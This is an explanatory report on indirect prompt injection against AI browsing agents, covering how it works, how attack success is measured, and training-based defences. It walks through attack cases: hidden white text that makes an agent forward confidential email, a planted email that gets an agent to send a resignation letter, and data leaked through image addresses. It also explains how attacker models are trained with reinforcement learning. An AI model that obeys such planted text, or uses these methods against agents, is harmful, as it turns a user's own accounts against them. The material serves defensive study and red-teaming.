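# Hardening browsing agents against prompt injection, and why the problem remains open

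## How a web page can take control of a browsing agent

A browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser on a user's behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with such an agent built in, and Anthropic offers one as a Chrome extension. A user can ask the agent to fill in a form, find a product or work through email, and it goes from site to site much as a person would.

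A browsing agent has to read the content of the sites it visits, and some of that content may come from people who wish the user harm. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user. Developers harden their agents by repeatedly looking for attacks that succeed and changing the model or the system around it so that fewer do. It is hard to judge how much progress they have made, partly because testers count successful attacks in different ways.

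### The agent's loop

A browsing agent works in a loop that starts with the user's request. The software adds the current page, as a screenshot, text or both, to the model's context, which is the accumulated material the model uses to produce its next output. The model then reasons about what to do next and chooses an action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind an early agent called Operator, describes a cycle that repeats until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user. That model also stops to ask the user before sensitive steps such as entering login details.

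Ordinary code, not the model, operates the browser. It carries out the action the model has chosen, captures the new state of the screen and sends that back to the model for the next round, according to Microsoft's instructions for developers of such agents.

The agent's context grows with each step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, describe an interaction history that holds the user's instructions, the agent's observations and the agent's responses at each step. What the agent read on one site may therefore still be available to it on the next. The user is often already logged in to accounts in the browser the agent controls. When the agent presses "send" in the user's mail account, the mail service receives an ordinary request from the user's own session.

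### Where the attack enters

Anthropic illustrates the attack with a user who asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One of the emails looks like a vendor inquiry, but it also contains white text that the user cannot see, with instructions for the agent to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it drafts the replies.

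This attack can work even when every part of the loop functions as designed. The agent opens the email because the user asked it to. The full text of the email, including the white text, enters the context alongside the user's request. If the model treats the hidden sentences as part of its task, it next tries to find the confidential emails and forward them, and the code executes those actions like any others. The agent then writes the drafts, so the user gets the result they expected.

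The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, says in its *Technical Blog* that current agents are vulnerable because they generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the data for the task in a single input. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) also point to the lack of a reliable way to separate instructions from data within that input.

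Besides using white text, attackers can hide instructions in parts of a web page that a browser never displays, such as metadata and code comments. An agent that reads the underlying page may take these in too. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web were in such parts. An agent that works only from screenshots would not receive that text, but images can also carry attacks. Wang and colleagues cite WebInject, a method that computes small changes to a page's appearance so that the screenshot steers the agent towards the attacker's goal. WebInject requires access to the agent's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would not normally have.

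### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" is older than today's browsing agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, abandoned a translation task because the text it was given to translate contained an order to do something else. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, basing it on SQL injection, a classic attack on databases. In SQL injection, a carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user typed. If the user typed part of a command, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

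Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately too. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

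More recent work offers part of an explanation. Developers label the parts of a model's input by role, for example to distinguish a user's message from other text, but a model may also identify a text's role by its style. In a 2026 paper summarised by Willison, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell rewrote attack texts to look less like what a model expects in a given role, while keeping their meaning. Average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. They call the underlying failure "role confusion". If they are right, labelling the vendor's email by role does not guarantee that the model will treat its contents accordingly.

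In Goodside's examples, the user supplied the hostile text, which is called direct injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which an attacker with no access to the victim's conversation leaves instructions where an application is likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time. From a sidebar in the Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see them.

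Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways of delivering an injection. An attacker can post it on a public page and wait, perhaps pushing the page up the search rankings. The attacker can also email it to the target or trick users into pasting it in themselves. The injection can also arrive in stages, with a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They argued that when an application retrieves untrusted text and feeds it to a model, processing that text is much like executing arbitrary code.

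### Jailbreaks and browser exploits

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking because people often use the first term when they mean the second. By his definitions, quoted in the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. If the application doesn't join the two, the attack isn't prompt injection. With browsing agents, the victims usually differ as well. A jailbreaker is typically a user who wants something the developer has forbidden, whereas in the vendor email example the user is the one who gets robbed. A safety filter for dangerous topics isn't designed to stop that attack, because forwarding an email is a permissible act.

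Indirect injection also differs from the usual attacks on browsers. Browsers protect users from hostile pages through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on a page from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number in a page's address. Attackers can get around the policy with cross-site scripting, in which they insert a malicious script into the victim site itself, where it runs with that site's rights.

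An attacker who injects a prompt doesn't need such a script. In the attack Wang and colleagues describe, the agent visits a page with private data, then visits a page at another origin that contains planted instructions, and writes the private data into the second page. The browser has no script to block because the planted text directs the agent to move the data. The same leak can happen without an attacker. If a page embeds a frame from another site and the user asks the agent to write a summary of what is on screen in a text box on that page, an agent that summarises everything visible will copy the frame's data into the page around it.

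Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy," for a program that is tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes that researchers now apply the term to browsing agents, and tests a case that fits it. The user's task only requires reading, but text on the page leads the agent to a second site, where it approves an access request that the user never mentioned.

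### Why browsing raises the stakes

Any application that feeds outside text to a model is open to injection. Anthropic gives two reasons why browsing makes it worse. The first is that an attack can sit in many places, since any page, embedded document, advertisement or script the agent meets could contain one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) adds attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and forum posts, and calls the attack surface "effectively unbounded". An attacker can also place an injection in a comment under someone else's post, without owning a website, so a user who keeps to reputable sites is still exposed.

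A successful attack can also do more damage through a browsing agent than through a chatbot. Planted text may make a chatbot give a wrong answer, which a careful reader may notice, but an agent in a logged-in browser can take many of the actions that the user can take. OpenAI's examples of possible harm are forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud. In its demonstration, an injected email made the agent resign from the user's job. The damage depends heavily on which accounts the agent is logged in to, so OpenAI advises users to run it logged out when a task does not require an account.

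These attacks also take little effort to repeat. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic considers the danger greatest when a model can both read private data and act for the user. Most of what people want a browsing agent for involves both, and researchers have already made such attacks work against released products.

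### How testers count successful attacks

Testers usually use scenarios to measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. In a scenario, as CAISI uses the term, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data containing an attack that tries to make it complete a malicious task as well. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

Testers usually try each scenario more than once, so the success rate they report depends on how they count. A per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. A per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The table shows both for an invented test with 10 scenarios and 10 attempts at each.

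| Scenario | Attempts | Successful attempts | At least one success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Comment under a product listing | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Eight other scenarios | 80 | 0 | No |
| **All ten scenarios** | **100** | **2 (2%)** | **2 of 10 (20%)** |

Both figures are correct. The 2% is how often a single planted message works. The 20% is more useful if the attacker can keep trying, or if a developer wants to know how many scenarios are vulnerable. If both successes had occurred in the same scenario, the per-attempt rate would still be 2%, but the per-scenario rate would drop to 10%.

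A per-scenario rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2%, that is about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

Some scenarios are far easier to attack than others. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on each task. Successes also cluster in Anthropic's results. In a coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before acting, but at least one attempt succeeded in 23 of the scenarios. For browsing, Anthropic tested the same model in 129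 web environments with ten attempts at each and, as VentureBeat reported, published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments where at least one did.

Tests also differ in whether the attacks are adapted to the target. A static benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks written before the tested defence is known, while an adaptive attacker, human or machine, revises the attack after seeing how the target responds. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. In tests published in January 2025, CAISI ran existing attacks against an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for that model, using some of the simulated office tasks to develop the attacks and others to test them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

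The model is old now, but static tests have become even less informative with newer models, many of which resist the known attacks almost completely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this as a reason for studying competitions among human attackers. Adaptive tests can instead overstate the risk. Anthropic calls its own deliberately permissive because the attacker gets many attempts and can optimise against the exact test scenarios. A real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each new attempt.

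Attack success rates also depend on whether testers attack the model alone or with safeguards outside its training, such as classifiers, confirmations and site restrictions. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with the newest safeguards. The lower rate is relevant to people who use that extension, but a developer who builds a different product on the same model without those safeguards can expect a rate closer to 8.0%.

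A safeguard can appear to help by one of the two ways of counting and hurt by the other. In the coding test, Anthropic also tried its probes, which inspect tool results (the pages, emails and files that reach the model) for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With probes on, the per-attempt success rate against Claude Mythos 5 fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Much of that is probably chance, since the spread of such rare successes across scenarios can easily vary.

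These rates don't measure how much harm a successful attack does. CAISI's average of 57% weights five malicious tasks equally, though they ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

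## What developers say about solving it, and the reasons they give

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Brave have all published warnings about prompt injection since the middle of 2025. The warnings differ in how much they claim, though people often quote them together as if every company had said the problem can't be solved. In some, the company says only that attacks still succeed. In others, it adds that no existing method guarantees an attack will fail, and in a few it predicts that no method ever will. A single successful attack proves the first claim, but the prediction needs an argument from how language models work, because nobody can test every future method.

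### Attacks still succeed

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025. That week its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). In November, Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent is immune and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. Both companies were describing the problem as it stood then. Anthropic said it was aiming for agents that can handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", which leaves open how far the risk can fall.

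In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, published on 8 December, Parker (2025), a member of Google's Chrome security team, called indirect prompt injection an open challenge and the "primary new threat" to all agentic browsers. Google says it aims to make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm. Parker calls the model that reads the page and plans the next action "inherently vulnerable", but the phrase doesn't describe the whole browser, because Google has surrounded that model with other checks.

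Brave, which makes a rival browser, had already tested several competitors. On 21 October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, called the weakness a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers and wrote that agentic browsing would remain "inherently dangerous" until there were categorical safety improvements across browsers.

Perplexity's position is clearer from its tests than from any general statement. Before launching Comet, it hired the security company Trail of Bits, whose auditors found four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail (Trail of Bits, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). In October 2026, Perplexity researchers and colleagues at Purdue University published a new benchmark in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that attacks that worked on only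 a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached success rates of up to 95.41% after a program revised them for the target.

Outsiders also kept breaking released products in 2026. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had tricked Atlas and Comet into bypassing their guardrails. A month later, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams in *AI agent security* that had broken AI agents within ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets.

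### What a guarantee would cover

In July 2025, Microsoft distinguished between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some attempts. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

In one of Microsoft's examples, an injected instruction can make an assistant include an image in its answer, with the user's private data written into the image's web address. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a leak, Microsoft took steps to block this route in a way that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The model may still follow the injected instruction, but the data can't leave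 by that route.

This guarantee covers an outcome, but the injection itself may still succeed. Microsoft describes deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research challenge. Information-flow control uses ordinary code to track where data came from and restrict what it may influence. It extends such guarantees to more outcomes, but it too is only a partial answer.

OpenAI was less specific in December 2025, when it wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". It didn't call them impossible, and it didn't say whether it meant guarantees against injection or against particular kinds of harm. The difference matters to users because a browser that can't send money without a working confirmation step protects their bank accounts even when its agent has been fooled, provided they read the confirmation.

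A deterministic rule also protects only against what its author thought to exclude. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel described cases in which lists of permitted commands had made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. He concluded that defenders should put more effort into constraining what a compromised agent can do.

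Whether an agent needs a guarantee against prompt injection depends on what it can do. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes an attack less likely but doesn't eliminate this class of attack, and that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable when an agent can use email or banking. An agent that only compares kettle prices could fail more often without much harm. Microsoft's undated guidance for organisations, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, tells designers to treat successful attacks as inevitable and plan to contain them. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

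### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison's comparison with SQL injection suggests the parameterised query as a fix. It sends the command and the data to the database separately. If a program supplies a customer's name as a parameter, the database treats it as a name even if it looks like a command, so the programmer doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's wording.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles commands differently from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the model receives the request,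 the CV and any instruction hidden in the CV as the same kind of text.

Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. In a technique called spotlighting, Microsoft puts delimiters around untrusted text, inserts a special character between its words or encodes the whole passage, and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. This can help, but it depends on the model following that instruction, whereas a database is built to treat a parameter only as data. Microsoft therefore classes spotlighting as probabilistic, and David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't make it.

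Brave suggested that Comet should clearly separate the user's instructions from a website's contents before sending both to the model, but this runs into the same difficulty. Willison replied, "If only it were that easy!", since the model receives the two joined in one stream. Software outside the model can keep them apart, but the problem arises when a single model has to read both and decide what to do.

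In the NCSC post, David C first writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He then goes further, arguing that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies and that the risk can only be reduced. He adds that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent that has just read a stranger's email from sending mail as the user. That would block the vendor email attack, but it would also prevent some of the work people want agents to do with their inboxes.

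His historical comparison is also less comforting than it may look, because developers of browsing agents have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, when an effective fix existed but many website owners hadn't adopted it. Better defaults have since made the attacks rare.

### Why an agent can't just ignore instructions in pages

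Telling an agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a page would block some legitimate tasks. If a user asks it to install a printer by following the guide on the manufacturer's website, the agent must either refuse or make an exception to the rule. An attacker will then try to write instructions that fit the exception. For example, someone could post an extra step in the comments under the guide, asking for a file of system details "for support", and the agent would have to judge whether that step belongs to the task. Allowing page instructions whenever the user has asked for them doesn't settle this, because the user did ask the agent to follow instructions on the page.

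Most tasks involve instructions on a web page, even when the user never mentions them. A form may specify the format for a date of birth, and a shop may require customers to choose a size before paying. Chen and colleagues point out that pages are full of legitimate instructions, including button labels and help text, which a detector must distinguish from attempts to manipulate the agent. When they asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to find injections, the models wrongly flagged roughly 19–28% of harmless pages.

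Microsoft points out that developers include text in a model's input because they want it to be able to influence the output. If no influence were allowed, there would be no reason to let the agent read the page. Influence is an attack when it works against the user, and the text alone may not show whether it does.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email that posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Among ordinary action items, it claimed that the user's assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about a new employee process.

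A request that broad makes the planted step look relevant. To reject the step, the assistant would need to know that the compliance system was fake, or at least that the sender had no right to authorize it. OpenAI therefore compares spotting such an attack to spotting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. An assistant that can't detect the lie could still ask the user before sending employee details anywhere new.

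### How far the comparison with scams goes

OpenAI wrote in its December statement that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away access or information. OpenAI's advice page for users, *Understanding prompt injections*, defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

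The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. Users can learn to recognise phishing, but only the developer can fix the model. By treating the two as equivalent, the article argues, OpenAI shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

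The comparison does fit many recent attacks. The restructuring email would need few changes to deceive a new employee. The comparison also leads to sensible design advice. OpenAI imagines a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will lie to or threaten. The employer gives the worker rules but also uses software to cap refunds, so that one successful lie can't cost too much. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, then building those. That work falls to whoever builds the system, so The Decoder's complaint about responsibility applies better to the December statement than to the March one.

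The comparison doesn't fully explain why agents fail, though. An office worker wouldn't mistake white text in a stranger's email for an order from the boss, but a model can make that kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues found that some models could recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task. People who have recognised a scam don't usually go on to pay. Scammers also have to persuade people one at a time, whereas a single planted text can compromise many agents.

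We also can't infer from the comparison what level of risk to expect. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human, although it says this won't always be feasible or cost-effective. If that's right, injection could become rare without ever being solved. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that OpenAI's way of searching for attacks would be enough. He said it can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wanted clearer boundaries around what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

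### Whether a guarantee is impossible

OpenAI's "unlikely" and David C's "may never" are predictions, and neither comes with a proof. The security writer Bruce Schneier has made stronger statements. In November 2025, he repeated his earlier view that the weakness is a fundamental property of current language models in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025). He argued that attackers have infinitely many possible injections and that defenders cannot block them as a class without "some new fundamental science", which still leaves room for a solution. By 31 July 2026 he was less conditional, writing in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026): "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case."

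A commenter who goes by A Nonny Bunny objected that the paper Schneier had cited was about jailbreaks and proved nothing about prompt injection. The commenter granted it was plausible that models which read a single undifferentiated stream would always be somewhat prone to confusion about which tokens to trust, but said other architectures seemed possible.

Another commenter, Clive Robinson, tried to give a more general proof using communication theory. Two parties who share a secret can hide messages in ordinary traffic, and an observer without the secret sees nothing unusual. He concluded that no guard watching a model's input and output could stop every injection. Even if he is right about hidden messages, his argument covers only detection. The attacker still needs a message that the model can decode and will act on, and code that prevents the agent from sending mail works even if nobody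 notices the message.

Robinson had also invoked Gödel, Tarski and Turing in a comment on Schneier's earlier post, and Keith Douglas replied there with the example of software that scans websites for vulnerabilities. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, so a perfect scanner can't exist. People use imperfect scanners anyway because they can tolerate some errors, and the theorem doesn't determine how close to perfect a scanner can get. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an impossibility theorem as a reason to give up, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who searches for the cases a defence misses.

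The argument from architecture is more persuasive than the appeals to theorems, but it applies only to models that work like current ones. A model that reliably tracked where each sentence came from would answer much of David C's objection, and the white text in the vendor's email could no longer pass for the user's request. The printer guide would remain a problem, because the agent would know that the extra step came from the page but would still have to decide whether the user wanted it followed. Parameterised queries work well partly because nobody wants a database to execute customer data as commands, whereas people do want agents to act on what they read. A similar guarantee for agents would therefore probably require giving up some of those tasks.

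### The July 2026 claim of a solution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the technology news site The Decoder published an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It cited Anthropic's report that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and explained that this result held only with Anthropic's auto mode switched on. Auto mode combines probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

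The headline is defensible, because people use the whole product, safeguards included. An attacker has to get past the probes, the model and the check on actions, so three imperfect defences may let very few attacks through if they fail on different ones. A user deciding whether to let an agent read email has more reason to care about the remaining risk than about whether a guarantee is possible in principle.

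But zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, and attacks worked in about 2.3% of all such scenarios, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Anthropic also chose the scenarios and the attacker, and another attacker might find something that this one missed. The added protections are classifiers, so they are probabilistic in Microsoft's sense. The result is evidence against the claim that attacks still succeed, at least for one product configuration, but it has no bearing on whether a guarantee is possible.

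Schneier was responding to the same release when he called prevention impossible in general. He also wrote that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases", and quoted a separate benchmark on which Opus 5 did best of the models tested, though attackers still sometimes succeeded. His view conflicts with The Decoder's only if "solved" means that no attack can work, rather than that attacks on one product have become very rare. The break of Claude for Chrome that Constantin reported came days before the release, so it doesn't settle whether the problem is solved.

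### What the speakers stand to gain

A developer that says prompt injection may never go away partly protects itself, because it can point to the warning if an attack later succeeds. The warning also makes continuous hardening sound like the natural response. OpenAI's statement accompanied a security update to Atlas and praised the method behind the update. Still, the admission is more credible than a boast would be, because it gives cautious customers a reason to stay away.

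Claims of progress help sell products more directly. Anthropic said in November that the improvements had informed its decision to offer Claude for Chrome to everyone on its Max plan. The zero in July depends on protections built into Anthropic's own products, so it also helps the company promote them over rival products built on the same model. Google's tone varies with its audience. Parker told readers of a security blog that the planning model is inherently vulnerable, while Google Cloud offers business customers a "robust, layered architecture". Perplexity advertised a 91% detection rate for its first detector, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, and Perplexity's *BrowseSafe++* paper introduces a successor.

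Brave gains when people distrust its competitors' agents. Chaikin and Sahib disclose this interest at the start of *Agentic Browser Security*, their report on a flaw in Comet, by saying that Brave is developing its own agent. Two of the outside critics, Fogel and Eriksen, work for security companies, which also have products to sell. The NCSC sells no browser or filter, and David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

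## Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train a model to follow fewer injected instructions, even if they can't guarantee that it will ignore all of them. This is harder than training a model to turn down dangerous requests, because refusing isn't enough. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent reading a contaminated email has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task. An agent that stopped work whenever a page looked suspicious would resist many attacks, but few people would want to use it.

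### Fixed sets of injections

Two early methods, StruQ and SecAlign, trained models on injections that researchers had prepared in advance. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved delimiters, then fine-tunes the model on data containing injections to respond as it should if they weren't there. Unlike Microsoft's spotlighting, which instructs a model to respect such markers, StruQ trains it to do so. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to the same contaminated input and trains the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that obeys the injection. Meta SecAlign is a set of open models trained this way.

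These defences fared badly once attackers could adapt. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who optimised against the trained models got past StruQ and Meta SecAlign. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) weakened Meta SecAlign with much less effort by hand-rewriting 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks. They kept the attacker's goal and the place where the text appeared, but presented the malicious step as part of a plausible workflow and gave the agent several reasonable things to do first. The success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 6.2% (three attacks) to 20.8% (ten attacks).

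Yang and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of examples teaches a model what injections usually look like, so it helps little against injections that look different. They and other researchers now use Meta SecAlign as a baseline for newer methods.

### OpenAI's loop for ChatGPT Atlas

Once a model resists every attack in a fixed set, it has little left to learn from them, so further hardening needs new attacks that still work. Reinforcement learning can produce these by having a model make many attempts and training it to make the kinds that score well more likely. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, applied this method to indirect prompt injection. Earlier automated methods had struggled there because attackers' goals vary so much that no single grader can tell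 whether an attack has succeeded.

In December 2025, OpenAI described the loop it was using to harden the Atlas agent:

1. An attacker, which is itself a language model, drafts an injection.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across that text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the draft in light of this record and runs the simulation again, usually several times, before it commits to a final version.
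4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when its attack succeeds, so it improves over many attempts.
5. OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
6. OpenAI ships the new checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model after this training.

OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to make changes outside the model, such as to monitoring or to the safety instructions it places in the agent's context. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can feed the technique into the loop and imitate it.

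OpenAI had already released a checkpoint trained this way to all Atlas users when it wrote about the loop. Its post didn't include success rates from before and after the update, so readers couldn't judge how much the update had helped.

### The resignation letter

OpenAI illustrated the loop with an attack its automated attacker had found. The attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the letter instead of writing the reply.

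OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, but in describing this attack it doesn't say whether the user saw such a request. OpenAI used the attack to harden Atlas further. Training of this kind should teach the agent to ignore the instructions injected in the email and write the out-of-office reply.

The example also helps explain why OpenAI chose reinforcement learning. For the attack to work, the agent had to find the email, drop the user's task, write a letter and send it to the right person. The attacker gets no reward until the agent sends the letter, and even then nobody can say which sentence in the email made the attack work. OpenAI calls such rewards sparse and delayed. Some of its attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps.

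Reinforcement learning can train a model to write attacks using only a score at the end of each attempt, whereas ordinary supervised training would need someone to supply a good attack for the model to copy. Another family of methods adjusts an attack's wording by calculating how each token affects the target's output. He and colleagues note that this doesn't work directly on agents, because the calculation can't pass through the tool calls an agent makes between stretches of text.

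RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published attack tools, show how a model can learn from such a score. For each malicious goal, the attacker model writes a group of candidate injections. A candidate scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the training algorithm then calculates its advantage

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *r* is the candidate's score, *μ* is the group's average and *σ* is its standard deviation. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight candidates succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

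If all eight fail, they get the same score and the attacker learns nothing from them. Sparse rewards can therefore slow early training. *CoER* (2026), which also trains an attacker, deals with this by first having it imitate successful attacks generated by other models.

### Why access to the agent's reasoning helps

The simulator gives OpenAI's attacker the agent's reasoning as well as a score, and the reasoning can show why an attack failed. If an early draft of the resignation email fails, the agent may have skipped the email, or it may have read it and judged it fraudulent. Both attempts score zero, but the first might need a new subject line and the second a more convincing pretext.

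OpenAI doesn't disclose those reasoning traces to outside users, so outsiders attacking Atlas have to infer from the agent's behaviour why an attempt failed. OpenAI hopes this difference will let its own attacker find weaknesses first. The traces make each of its attempts more informative, but they don't limit how many outsiders try or what kinds of attack they think of, and outsiders need to find only one attack that OpenAI has missed.

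A later experiment at OpenAI supports the idea that feedback helps attackers, although it didn't isolate the effect of hidden reasoning. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared an attacker model that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both used the same number of queries to a target. Revising broke more of the targets, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The feedback in their full system can include the target's token probabilities, which could show an attacker that it is getting closer even when the target still resists.

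### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, the attacker that came out of this work, in July 2026. The company trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender. The training software gives the attacker a malicious goal, such as sending private data to an outside address, and one place it may alter. In the browsing tasks, the attacker edits the text of a single website. In tasks that imitate an agent like Atlas, which works from screenshots, it uses an image generator to change one region of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a user comment. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance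 by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach, and a rejected attack receives no reward. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the injection in place.

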